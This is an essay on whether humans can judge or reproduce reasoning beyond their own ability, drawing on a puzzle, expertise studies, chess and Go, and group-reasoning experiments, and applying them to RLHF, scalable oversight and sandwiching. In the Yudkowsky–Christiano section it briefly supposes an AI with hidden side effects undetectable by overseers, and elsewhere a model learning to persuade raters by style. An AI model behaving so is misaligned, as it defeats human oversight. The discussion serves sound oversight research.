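# Whether Humans Can Judge or Reproduce Reasoning Beyond Their Own Capacity

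## Producing, reproducing and judging a piece of reasoning

People can often follow, repeat or check reasoning that they could not have come up with themselves. A student can work through a proof that only a great mathematician could have found, and a patient can choose between two doctors without knowing much medicine. Philosophers and teachers have long asked how far these abilities extend. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because people train and supervise AI systems partly by judging their output, which may include work those people could not have done themselves.

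To *produce* a piece of reasoning is to arrive at it independently, without having seen it before. To *reproduce* it is to repeat it after seeing it, either word for word or by applying its method to new cases. To *judge* it is to decide whether the reasoning or its conclusion is correct, and the *judge* is the person or model that decides. Reproducing and judging each cover several abilities, and a magazine puzzle from 1914 is enough to distinguish them.

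### The house-number puzzle

In December 1914 the *Strand Magazine* of London printed a puzzle about a man who lived on a street in the Belgian town of Louvain. The houses on his side of the street were numbered one, two, three and so on, and the numbers below his added up to the same total as the numbers above it. There were more than fifty houses on that side and fewer than five hundred. Readers had to find his house number.

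According to Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions*, Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, an Indian student at Cambridge, found the answer in a few minutes by trial and error. He then put the puzzle to his friend Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught mathematician, who was cooking. Ramanujan dictated a continued fraction that gave the answers for streets of every length. A continued fraction is a whole number plus or minus a fraction whose denominator contains a further fraction, and so on. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the solution should be a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to mind.

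The algebra needs nothing beyond school mathematics. Let x be the house and n the number of houses:

1 + 2 + … + (x − 1) = (x + 1) + … + n

The left side equals x(x − 1)/2 and the right side equals n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2, so 2x² = n(n + 1). Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 to both sides turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

With y for 2n + 1, the task is to find whole numbers that satisfy y² − 8x² = 1, an example of what mathematicians call a Pell equation. Waldschmidt (2022), in *On the Ramanujan street puzzle of Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis*, gets every solution from the powers of 3 + 2√2. In the present notation his result becomes a recipe for stepping from one solution to the next:

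(y, x) → (3y + 8x, y + 3x)

The pair (3, 1) stands for a street with a single house. The recipe then gives (17, 6), (99, 35) and (577, 204), which stand for streets of 8, 49 and 288 houses. Only the last falls within the puzzle's limits, so the man lived at number 204.

### Repeating, applying and following

Copying Ramanujan's answer as he dictated it took no mathematics beyond the notation. It also preserved very little of his thinking. Butcher, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, could only guess which fraction Ramanujan had in mind, and proposed

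3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …))).

Cutting this continued fraction off after successive terms gives 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204, where the numerator is 2n + 1 and the denominator is the house number. The blog Flying Colours Maths gets the same pairs from the ordinary continued fraction of √8, where only every second result is a solution, and Bhavana gets them from the continued fraction of √2. These writers can all reproduce every answer on Ramanujan's list, but they can't say which route he took.

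Applying the method takes somewhat more than copying it. A student who knows it and can multiply will solve the problem for a street of between 500 and 5,000 houses by taking one more step, to (3363, 1189), which gives house 1,189 out of 1,681. In *Mathematical Discovery*, the mathematician George Pólya wrote that imitating a solution may be easy on a closely similar problem but "more difficult or scarcely possible" when the resemblance is weaker.

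A small change to the puzzle supports his point. Suppose the houses carry only odd numbers, as they do on one side of many real streets. If the man lives in the kth house out of N, the numbers below his add up to (k − 1)² and those above to N² − k². Writing u for his own house number, 2k − 1, the condition becomes u² − 2N² = −1. The old recipe no longer works, since neither its starting pair nor its coefficients fit. The right one is (u, N) → (3u + 4N, 2u + 3N), starting from (1, 1), and it leads to house 41 on a street of 29 houses, with a total of 400 on either side. Someone who has only memorised the original recipe probably can't work this out, but someone who knows that it amounted to multiplying by 3 + 2√2 can do so in a few lines.

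Following each step is a different skill again. To see that the recipe always works, a student expands

(3y + 8x)² − 8(y + 3x)² = y² − 8x².

The 48xy terms cancel, so whenever one pair satisfies the equation, the next pair does too. A student who gets this far has good reason to be certain of the result but may still have no idea how anyone thought of the 3 and the 8. In the preface to *How to Solve It*, Pólya recalled that as a student he could see that the solutions in his lectures worked, but kept asking, "how is it possible to invent such a solution?"

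People can also easily believe they have followed more of an argument than they have. The expansion proves that every pair from the recipe is a solution, but it does not prove that the recipe finds every solution, which is needed to show that 204 is the *only* answer between the limits. For that, Bhavana relies on a theorem that every solution in positive whole numbers appears among the cut-off forms of the relevant continued fraction. A student must either follow the proof as well or take the theorem on trust.

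### Checking the answer, choosing between arguments, trusting the source

This puzzle is unusually easy to check. A person with a calculator can confirm the answer without following the derivation. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 203 × 204/2 = 20,706, and the numbers from 205 to 288 add up to 41,616 − 20,910 = 20,706. The person can also confirm that there is no other answer, because 2x² = n(n + 1) means that n(n + 1)/2 must be a perfect square, and there are only 449 values of n to try.

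Without such a test, a person may have to choose between people who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two broad ways to do this: assessing the issue for oneself, or assessing how reliable the disputants are. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the second in *Experts* (2001), asking how a novice who remains a novice could have good grounds for believing one expert over another. Much of what experts say is, in his term, *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. *Exoteric* statements are outside the specialism, and a novice may be able to check them.

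Goldman then distinguished two kinds of justification that a listener can get from an argument. In direct justification, the listener has grounds for accepting the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the listener watches how the experts argue and infers which of them knows more. Suppose one mathematician claims that 204 is the only answer and another denies it. A listener who cannot assess the theorem about continued fractions can still notice that the doubter never produces a second house number when pressed. Goldman counted a pattern of such unanswered points as a real but inconclusive sign that the other expert knows more. He put much less weight on quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

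A person can trust a source on its track record without examining the argument. Goldman listed track records among five kinds of evidence open to a novice, along with the arguments themselves, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, and signs of bias. Ramanujan's career is a good test of how far a track record can be trusted. In 1913, while a clerk in Madras, he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy with more than 120 results and almost no proofs. According to Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?*, Hardy and his collaborator John Littlewood recognised some of the formulas as correct and decided that the many they did not recognise must be true too, because otherwise "no one would have the imagination to invent them".

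They were essentially right about the formulas. But the only results Hardy at first classed as both new and potentially important were Ramanujan's claims about counting prime numbers, and those were wrong. Ramanujan had assumed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros off the real axis, when it has infinitely many. His success with sums and integrals was poor evidence that he was right about primes, where Hardy warned him the theory is "full of pitfalls". Hardy was also an expert, so he could judge Ramanujan against results he already knew, which Goldman, borrowing from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. A layperson reading the same letter would have had no such results to compare it with.

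These abilities cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. Mahalanobis produced the answer and was still amazed by the method. A student can apply the recipe without following the proof that it works, and the person with the calculator can check the answer without knowing either. So even for one puzzle, whether people can judge reasoning beyond their own capacity depends on which claim they are judging and what they have to judge it with.

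### Why AI training depends on these distinctions

Developers of language models use human input in two main ways, which draw on different abilities. In demonstration training, people write good responses to a range of requests, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar responses more likely. A person who has learned the recipe can write worked solutions for as many streets as the developer wants. But because people have to write every example, the demonstrations can't include a proof that no one has found.

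Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, so the people need only judge. In its usual form the model writes two responses to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the standard assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

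1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. The developer sets the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by reward, to push the original model towards high-scoring responses. In principle this can carry a model past anything that its raters could have written.

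The reward model, though, receives only the rater's choice, not how the rater made it. A rater comparing the answers 204 and 209 can add up the houses to check them. Given two proofs that 204 is the only answer, the rater might follow both or might pick the one that reads better, and training counts both kinds of choice equally. If raters choose by style often enough, the model being trained with it learns to write whatever convinces them.

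The *overseer* is the person or system whose judgments are used to train or supervise an AI system, and the *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the AI system and its overseer on a given task. The gap varies by task, so a model can be far ahead of its overseer in number theory and behind on something else. It may also affect some of the overseer's abilities more than others. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post about AI oversight, accepts that explicit step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results but doubts that even an imagined, unlimited team of people working that way could replicate the intuitions behind them.

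*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems that outperform their overseers on the task at hand. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) expected methods for doing this to build on RLHF and similar techniques, but they expected those techniques to need further development before anyone could rely on them with models that know important things their overseers do not, or that try to mislead.

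A method of this kind is hard to test because the experimenter needs some way to check whether the overseer was right. Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who later score the result. The non-experts may question the model, retrain it or compare its answers with one another, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then examine its behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. The researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle, hoping to arrive at one that works the first time, with no expert to correct it.

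Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken writing. Could people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or textbook? They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with plausible evidence, but a model can be consistently wrong. The house-number puzzle would make a poor sandwiching task because the non-experts could simply add up the houses, and the design needs questions with no such shortcut. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people questioned a chat assistant.

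Sandwiching can measure how well non-experts oversee a model only if experts still surpass the model, because someone must be able to score the result. For a model that surpasses the experts too, researchers have to assume that a method that worked in these tests will still work when the gap between the model and its overseers is larger.

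## Whether people can learn to reproduce reasoning they could not originate

A student who extends the house-number recipe to a longer street is using a method that someone else found. Almost all education works like this, and other people discovered most of what any one scientist knows. Sociologists, mathematics educators and AI researchers have all tried to measure how much of the original reasoning a learner acquires. This is harder to establish, because people can often repeat a conclusion, and even defend it in conversation, without being able to do much else with it.

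### A sociologist among physicists

In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years with them, attending almost every conference and workshop they held. Collins (2016) recalled in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could discuss the physics quite well over lunch, but could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He called this *interactional expertise*, which he defined in *Actor’s and Analysts’ Categories in the Social Analysis of Science* as the ability to talk a science even if one cannot do it, whereas *contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work.

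To find out whether he had it, Collins took part in an imitation game, a test modelled on the parlour game that inspired the Turing test. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions by email, and Collins and another physicist each answered them. Nine more physicists from the field then read both unnamed sets of answers and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

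In 2015, after several years of much less contact with the field, he repeated the exercise with eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change if its laser were ten times as powerful. A good answer is that sensitivity improves at high frequencies, where the uneven arrival of photons is the main source of noise, and gets worse at low frequencies, where the pressure of the light shakes the mirrors. A person can learn that much from conversation, but working out that sensitivity changes by a factor of about three in each case takes a calculation.

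This time three gravitational-wave physicists answered as well, along with three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
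|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists rated Collins only two points below their own colleagues and well above the astronomers. His success seems to come from immersion in the field's conversations. In similar games, blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, which Collins attributes to blind people spending their lives in conversation with the sighted.

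The rules of the game helped him, though. *Spot the physicist*, a critical Physics World review of a book by Collins and Robert Evans, pointed out that mathematical questions were not allowed. Collins and Evans defended the rule by saying that physicists do not use mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers. The reviewer raised this with an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

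The reviewer also argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The 2015 marks count somewhat against this, since the astronomers answered poorly. Collins asked two physicists from another university to mark the same answers, and they gave the specialists an average of 22 and every other group, including Collins, 18. But a referee may have to redo a calculation, and the game did not measure the ability to do that. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) calls the distinction fruitful but finds inconsistencies and vagueness in how Collins and Evans use it.

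Collins's own marking exposed a more basic weakness. On a question about what kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground, he thought the physicists had it wrong. He had learned that the main benefit was protection from the shifting gravitational pull of the air as wind changes its density, which had been the accepted view ten years earlier. The physicists had since found this effect to be small and had begun to worry more about tiny ripples in the ground. Collins missed the change because he had stopped talking to them regularly, and he could not discover it alone because he could not do the calculations.

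### Matchsticks and ready-made formulas

Mathematics educators have studied a similar difference using problems that allow calculation. *A research framework for creative and imitative reasoning* (Lithner, 2008) calls reasoning imitative when a student recalls a complete answer or follows a known procedure. It calls reasoning creative when the student constructs a solution that is new to them, though not necessarily to others, and can argue that it is plausible based on the mathematical properties of the problem.

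*Learning mathematics through algorithmic and creative reasoning* (Jonsson, Norqvist and colleagues, 2014) compared these two ways of practising. In one task, matchsticks formed a row of squares. Some students received the formula y = 3x + 1 for the number of matches in x squares, with a worked example, and used it to answer a question about a particular row. Others saw the same picture without the formula and had to work out a method. The students with the formula got more right during practice, but those who had constructed their own methods did better on a later test.

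*The effect of explanations on mathematical reasoning tasks* (Norqvist, 2018) tested whether the first group only lacked an explanation of why the formula works, by adding a third group who received both the formula and an explanation. This group did about as well as students who had the formula alone, and worse on the test than students who had worked without it. So even a clear explanation may leave a student with little more than the procedure. However, these students were capable of finding the formulas themselves. Working without the formula was the more effective practice, and practice like this may not be possible when the reasoning is beyond the learner.

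A teacher can also use the matchsticks to tell repetition from mastery. A student can solve a new case, such as a row of 60 squares, just by using the formula 3x + 1, which gives 181. Changing the premises reveals more, because the student has to know that the 3 counts the matches each new square adds. With triangles the answer becomes 2x + 1, and with two rows of squares it becomes 5x + 2. The teacher can also plant an error, such as the argument that x squares need 4x matches because a square has four sides. Anyone who remembers the formula will see that the result is wrong, but finding the faulty step requires noticing that neighbouring squares share a match. Finally, the teacher can take the formula away and ask the student to work out alone how many matches a block of m rows and n columns needs, which is 2mn + m + n.

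Collins passed a test on new cases, but he made a mistake about underground detectors, of the kind that changing a problem's premises exposes. Asking him to do a calculation without help would have immediately shown that he was not a physicist.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can reproduce reasoning beyond their own, because programs have outplayed the best humans for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not already have and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

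AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, its activations. Before choosing a move the program also explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the space of activations that was more strongly present along the preferred continuation than along a worse one. With z⁺ and z⁻ for the activations in the two continuations at step t, they solved

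minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero, so that v represents one compact idea. They called each such v a concept.

Many of the concepts they found this way were familiar or applied to just one position, so the team filtered them. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving that concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did.

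Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without any verbal explanation or indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried unseen puzzles on the same concepts. One grandmaster improved from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, two others from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the first puzzles and 47% of the unseen ones.

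They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, eight gains, three ties and two losses can't give a standard error below about 0.3. The improvement would still be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

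It is less certain whether the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think experienced professionals are less prone to this. A comparison group taught from random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this. The researchers ran this comparison on the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions, but they did not repeat it with people because so few world champions were available.

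One of their puzzles suggests a further test. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour mattered because several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead if that pawn had moved, but would lose if it had not. A player who has understood the idea should refuse the sacrifice when the pawn has not moved, while one who has only learned that AlphaZero often makes surprising sacrifices might play it. The study had no puzzles of this kind, and it counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the work, also described grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it, so even players at this level could consider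 a good idea without preferring it.

### What Go players learned from machines

Go has provided evidence on a much larger scale since 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a strong Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves clearly improved after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new to the recorded games, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

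Memorisation could account for part of this. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Choi, Kang and colleagues, analyses about 750,000 professional moves and finds the largest gains early in the game, where players can prepare sequences at home with a program. But Henrik Karlsson's essay *After AI beat them, professional go players got better and more creative* cites an estimate by Shin's group that moves players could have memorised from a program explain only about 40% of the improvement. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than before. That looks more like players continuing unaided. However, no one assigned players to study with or without a program, so harder or different training in these years could also explain some of the improvement.

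### Why exact imitation is harder than it looks

The chess and Go studies measured how well people performed after seeing a stronger player's moves. A different standard, especially attractive in AI safety, is whether the imitator behaves exactly as the original would. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses Paul Christiano's plan for AI systems to learn to imitate people and for many such imitations to work together. Yudkowsky had doubts about teams of limited agents, but he found the idea of imitation exciting because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy.

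Training a system by rewarding its results gives no such assurance. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves Rubik's cubes. A developer can easily check that the program solves them, but not that it was designed to do only that. The program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would write only the cube solver.

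But he thought that imitating someone exactly was generally harder than outperforming them. It would be harder to build a program that a scholar could not tell apart from Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Go master, by its play than to build one that could beat him. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because they would need all the calculator's abilities as well as their own.

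The Go example is persuasive because many different moves may win a game, while an imitator has to find the one Shusaku would have played, even if it was a mistake. Chess research supports this. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes programs called Maia that were trained to predict the moves of amateurs at particular levels. Maia matched about half of those moves, and the far stronger program Stockfish matched fewer. However, Maia was predicting players in general rather than one particular person.

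Collins imitated physicists successfully while lacking much of their ability, but his test was too limited to make him a clear counterexample. He had to answer only a handful of written questions, with mathematics excluded, for readers who saw nothing else. The difficulty of imitating someone also depends heavily on the examiner. Gravitational-wave physicists gave the 2015 answers marks from 17 to 27, while two social scientists who did not know the field gave the same answers marks from 17 to 20, so someone who knew very little physics could have passed as a physicist with those two markers.

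Yudkowsky made the same distinction about AI. He argued that if we know only that people cannot tell an imitation from a person, the imitation could have any harmful property that people cannot detect. He would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller and otherwise the same, but a developer would have to know that this was the only difference. He also thought that an AI able to imitate people exactly would already be superintelligent, so developers would need a way to make a very dangerous system safe before they could begin.

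Christiano replied that he agreed perfect imitation was implausible and did not intend to rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some access to the weaker system's internal workings could look for unwanted side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations in which a system was likely to behave badly. Imperfect imitations would "mess up all over the place", but he wanted to keep their lower capability from making them dangerous. He considered both parts hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. On this view, safety depends more on whether an overseer can judge what is wrong with an imitation than on how good the imitation is.

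### When one model imitates another

Developers often run a machine version of the same experiment when they train one language model on another's output, a practice known as distillation. Early results were discouraging. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained smaller models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on more targeted tests, the imitators closed little or none of the gap in ability unless their training examples closely resembled the test questions. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the raters had mostly noticed the style.

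By 2025 developers were getting much better results by training models on long worked solutions instead of finished answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its R1 model, most of them step-by-step reasoning. One with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's solutions, it solved 47.0%. In this case, at least, copying a stronger model's reasoning was much more effective than trying to discover it.

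It is less clear what the student learns from the examples. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered the worked solutions before training on them. Using solutions that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with using correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it far more. This suggests that the student already had most of the mathematics it needed and was learning how to organise a long solution, including when to check its work and when to start again.

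That would also explain why the student's starting ability matters. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to three billion parameters did not reliably benefit from a strong model's long solutions and often learned more from shorter ones or from a weaker teacher. Schut and colleagues gave a similar reason for choosing world champions. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help, and AlphaZero's concepts were more likely to fall within that zone for players already near the top.

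### What human demonstrations can teach an AI system

If people and models both learn best from reasoning slightly beyond what they can already do, demonstrations may mostly help a model use abilities it has from earlier training. So even when a model clearly improves after training on human examples, developers can't assume it learned the underlying reasoning from them. They also can't rely on how expert the answers sound, which misled the raters in 2023. They would learn more by changing the premises of a demonstrated problem, or by inserting a mistake into a solution and asking the model to find it.

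The same caution applies to character. Developers can ask careful and honest people to write the demonstrations, and the model may well behave carefully and honestly on similar requests. But the imitation is inexact, and the people who inspect it can miss the differences. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a model's resemblance to good people in the cases someone has examined is weak evidence of how it will behave in other cases, though it gives no reason to expect every such model to behave badly.

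Human demonstrations are also limited by human ability, although a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can sometimes outperform that supervisor. AlphaZero got past this limit because the rules of chess determine who has won, so it could learn from results without any human examples. Most work has no such rule, so developers must rely at least partly on people's judgments.

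## Whether people recognise good reasoning they could not have produced

Human judgments can take an AI system further than human demonstrations only if people can recognise good reasoning they could not have produced. The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists gave small groups a problem that few people can solve alone.

One example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick only the cards that must be turned over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many people choose the A and the 4. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 10% to 20% of people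 solved the task alone, but 70% to 80% did after discussing it in small groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report these figures in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014).

### When the truth wins

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the correct answer as long as at least one member has it. Suppose each person has a 22% chance of solving a problem alone. A group of five would have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.78⁵) of answering correctly if truth wins, but only about a 7% chance if it decides by majority vote.

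In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), Patrick Laughlin and A. L. Ellis gave four conditions under which a group member who has found the answer to a problem can show the others that it is right. The members must agree on a system of ideas in which the problem has an answer, such as arithmetic. They must have enough information to reach that answer. Those who can't find the answer themselves must know enough about the system to recognise a correct solution when someone else proposes it. And the member with the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others. A problem that meets these conditions is highly *demonstrable*.

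The third condition matters most here because it separates judging from producing. Recognising a correct answer can require much less than finding it, as a code-breaking game illustrates. Each of ten letters stands for a different digit, and players propose sums in letters and receive the results in letters. If A + B comes back as CD, C must be 1, because two digits can't add up to more than 18. A player who would never have noticed this can see at once that it is right when someone else points it out. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three, four and five people broke the code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone.

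### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If b is the price of the ball in dollars, then b + (b + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Someone who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem can accept the correction without doing the algebra, by checking that a $1.05 bat costs a dollar more than a 5-cent ball and that the two prices add up to $1.10. They could have done this arithmetic before answering, but 10 cents felt right and they had no reason to try anything else.

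Trouche and colleagues gave this problem and two similar ones to 42 students in Paris. After answering each problem, a student read an argument from someone in an earlier session. The argument was printed without words like "obviously" or "I guess" that might show how sure its author had been. Across the three problems, students who had answered wrongly and then read an argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases, which is fewer than half. Students who had answered correctly and then read an argument for the wrong answer kept their own answer in all 35 cases.

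The experimenters left out signs of confidence because groups might reach the right answer just by following whoever sounds surest. Following the surest person would be a poor method for problems like this one. Koriat (2012) found that people's confidence depends on how widely others share their answer rather than on whether it is correct. When most people were wrong, following the more confident of two people led to worse decisions than the better individual made alone.

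A second experiment measured confidence directly. Participants read that Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and that Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. They were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one, and 62 of those 65 could then explain the right answer correctly. None of the 19 who had understood the problem from the start changed their minds. People who had been very confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to abandon it.

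To test whether these people merely liked the way the argument sounded, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which does depend on Linda. They showed a new group the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. It persuaded only 1 of the 26 people who had correctly said there was no way to tell. When the argument was valid, for the original question, it had persuaded 21 of the 50 who gave that answer. The wording was the same in both cases, so people were apparently responding to the logic.

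The researchers then had Swiss students discuss the original problem face to face, and the proportion with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had solved it alone. All 11 adopted the right answer, including four in which the most confident person had been wrong. The researchers excluded a twelfth group, which understood the logic but objected that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried. Afterwards each student tried two new problems, one with the same structure and one where the correct answer was that there was no way to tell. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 had agreed to the right answer but could not reliably apply the reasoning to new problems.

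Seeing the right answer seems to help people much less than discussing it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Mercier attributes results like these to an asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments. Reasoning leads to better conclusions when people disagree, because they then spend more of their effort evaluating each other's arguments.

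### Problems on which a correct argument fails

A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has he made? He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. But many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than he sold it for looks like a loss that cancels the first gain.

Trouche and colleagues gave a version of this problem to ten-year-olds, along with two other arithmetic problems. On the other two, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where at least one child had it. On the stamp problem it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and the children's confidence predicted which answer prevailed about as well as correctness did. The researchers suggest that children who had added up the money correctly could not explain what was wrong with the other calculation, which a listener needs to know when both calculations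 seem plausible.

Judges may also lack the necessary concepts. In a 1993 study by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. A point on the rim of a wheel travels further in a second than a point near the hub, but both turn through the same angle. Trouche and colleagues think children who had never learned this distinction may have had sensible arguments for the wrong answer. If so, discussion made the children's answers worse because they judged the arguments reasonably, given what they knew. An overseer who lacks the concepts an AI system is using might go wrong in the same way.

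Prior beliefs can interfere even with simple logic. One example is the argument "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, as replacing "roses" with "dogs" shows. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), asked 115 Argentine students to judge similar arguments, first alone and then in groups. Accuracy rose from 71% alone to 78% in groups. But when only one member had initially judged an argument correctly, the group adopted that judgment 27% of the time. Three quarters of the failures to adopt it involved a single invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

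This is much weaker than the Swiss result, although the two are not fully comparable. Massolo and Traversi offered only two options, valid or invalid, so a lone correct member may have guessed and had no argument to give. Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it. When the arguments were about abortion, which had been fiercely controversial in Argentina, majority opinion predicted the groups' answers better than "truth wins".

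### Weak performers looking at better work

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to recognise it. They tested university students on humour, logic and grammar. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average, but estimated they were at about the 62nd.

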